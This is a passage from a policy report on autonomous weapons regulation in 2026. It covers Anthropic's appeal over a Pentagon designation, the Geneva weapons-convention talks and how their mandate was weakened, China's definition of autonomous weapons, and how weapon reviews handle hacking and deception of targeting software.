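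Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that the designation "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact". *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank sided with the Pentagon.

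Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court appears not to have decided on the request by late November, so Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work.

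A supplier's contract is a weak substitute for law because it binds only that supplier's customers, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with looser terms.

### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

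A group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This characterisation is close to the American definition and does not require the system to use AI.

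The group's chairman told a United Nations committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says that 128 countries agreed to the text. That figure matches the convention's whole membership, so it is weak evidence of how many countries actively support the text. The group left open whether the elements should become binding law.

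The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the text to go further. Its *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military target only if fighters use it. This limit suits autonomous weapons because their sensors can identify a tank more easily than they can detect what people are doing inside a house.

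The review conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
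| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

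Under the final decision, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. Anews reports that the instrument is to address how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures.

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons raise problems that existing law does not address, and many also object morally to machines that choose whom to kill. Opponents say the law of war is already adequate. They may also want to protect weapons they have invested heavily in. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

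Russia seems to have been the main obstacle. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Moscow and Washington in his headline, but he writes that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" on the last night. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while American delegates looked for a compromise. The same report lists China, Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO states as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol, but also says that Britain, France and Germany were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of these states may have preferred a non-binding agreement but been willing to accept a protocol as a compromise.

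Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's parties, just over half. During the conference, the campaign counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to A News. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government risks little by voting for one.

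The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate does not rule out a protocol, but Russia or any other party will be able to block one in the same way in 2028.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not block such a treaty, but they would not have to join it. The mine ban has reduced production and use even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But since Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have withdrawn from it.

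### China's narrower definition

China's position shows how much the scope of a ban depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China said lethal autonomous weapons have five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of circumstances, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with such features while allowing "acceptable" ones.

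| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a weapon autonomous? | It selects and engages targets without further human action | Its human control must be absent throughout, among other features |
| Does the state support a ban? | No, it reviews weapons case by case | Yes, for "unacceptable" weapons |
| Is a munition that hunts a model of tank covered? | Yes, it needs senior review | Probably not banned if people can stop it |
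| Are the internal rules public? | The directive is, the latest targeting doctrine is not | China publishes no comparable directive |

China can support a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot be stopped and that attack regardless of the target. Such a ban would affect few weapons anyone is likely to build, since armies have little use for weapons like these. The American directive covers many more weapons but prohibits none of them. China has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons, but it publishes too little for outsiders to judge how it conducts these reviews.

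### Weapons that an enemy hacks or deceives

Most of these rules assume that a weapon does what its owner intended. Under the ICRC's guidance on Article 36, a state must assess a weapon's expected use but does not have to foresee every possible misuse. A reviewer could treat a takeover by an intruder as misuse and leave it out of the assessment. That reading is hard to defend if testers have already shown that such a takeover is possible, because it is then foreseeable.

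Deception is easier to fit into the review because it is a normal part of war. Additional Protocol I expressly allows camouflage, decoys and false information, so an enemy may put up fake plywood launchers to fool a drone. A state that reviews the drone only against undisguised targets has not assessed how it is expected to be used. The protocol does forbid killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning civilian status. That rule refers to betraying an adversary's confidence, so lawyers have yet to settle how it applies to a pattern that makes a lorry look like a bus to software but not to a person.

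In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing these weapons should consider safeguards including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is not binding and sets no standard for how secure a weapon must be.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes security and realistic testing mandatory, but it sets no required level of resistance to attack and does not cover decision-support software, which an enemy could feed false data. If false data leads such software to recommend a clinic as a target, the law of war still requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target. Neither the directive nor the law of war requires the military to tell the commander how easily an enemy could have altered the data.
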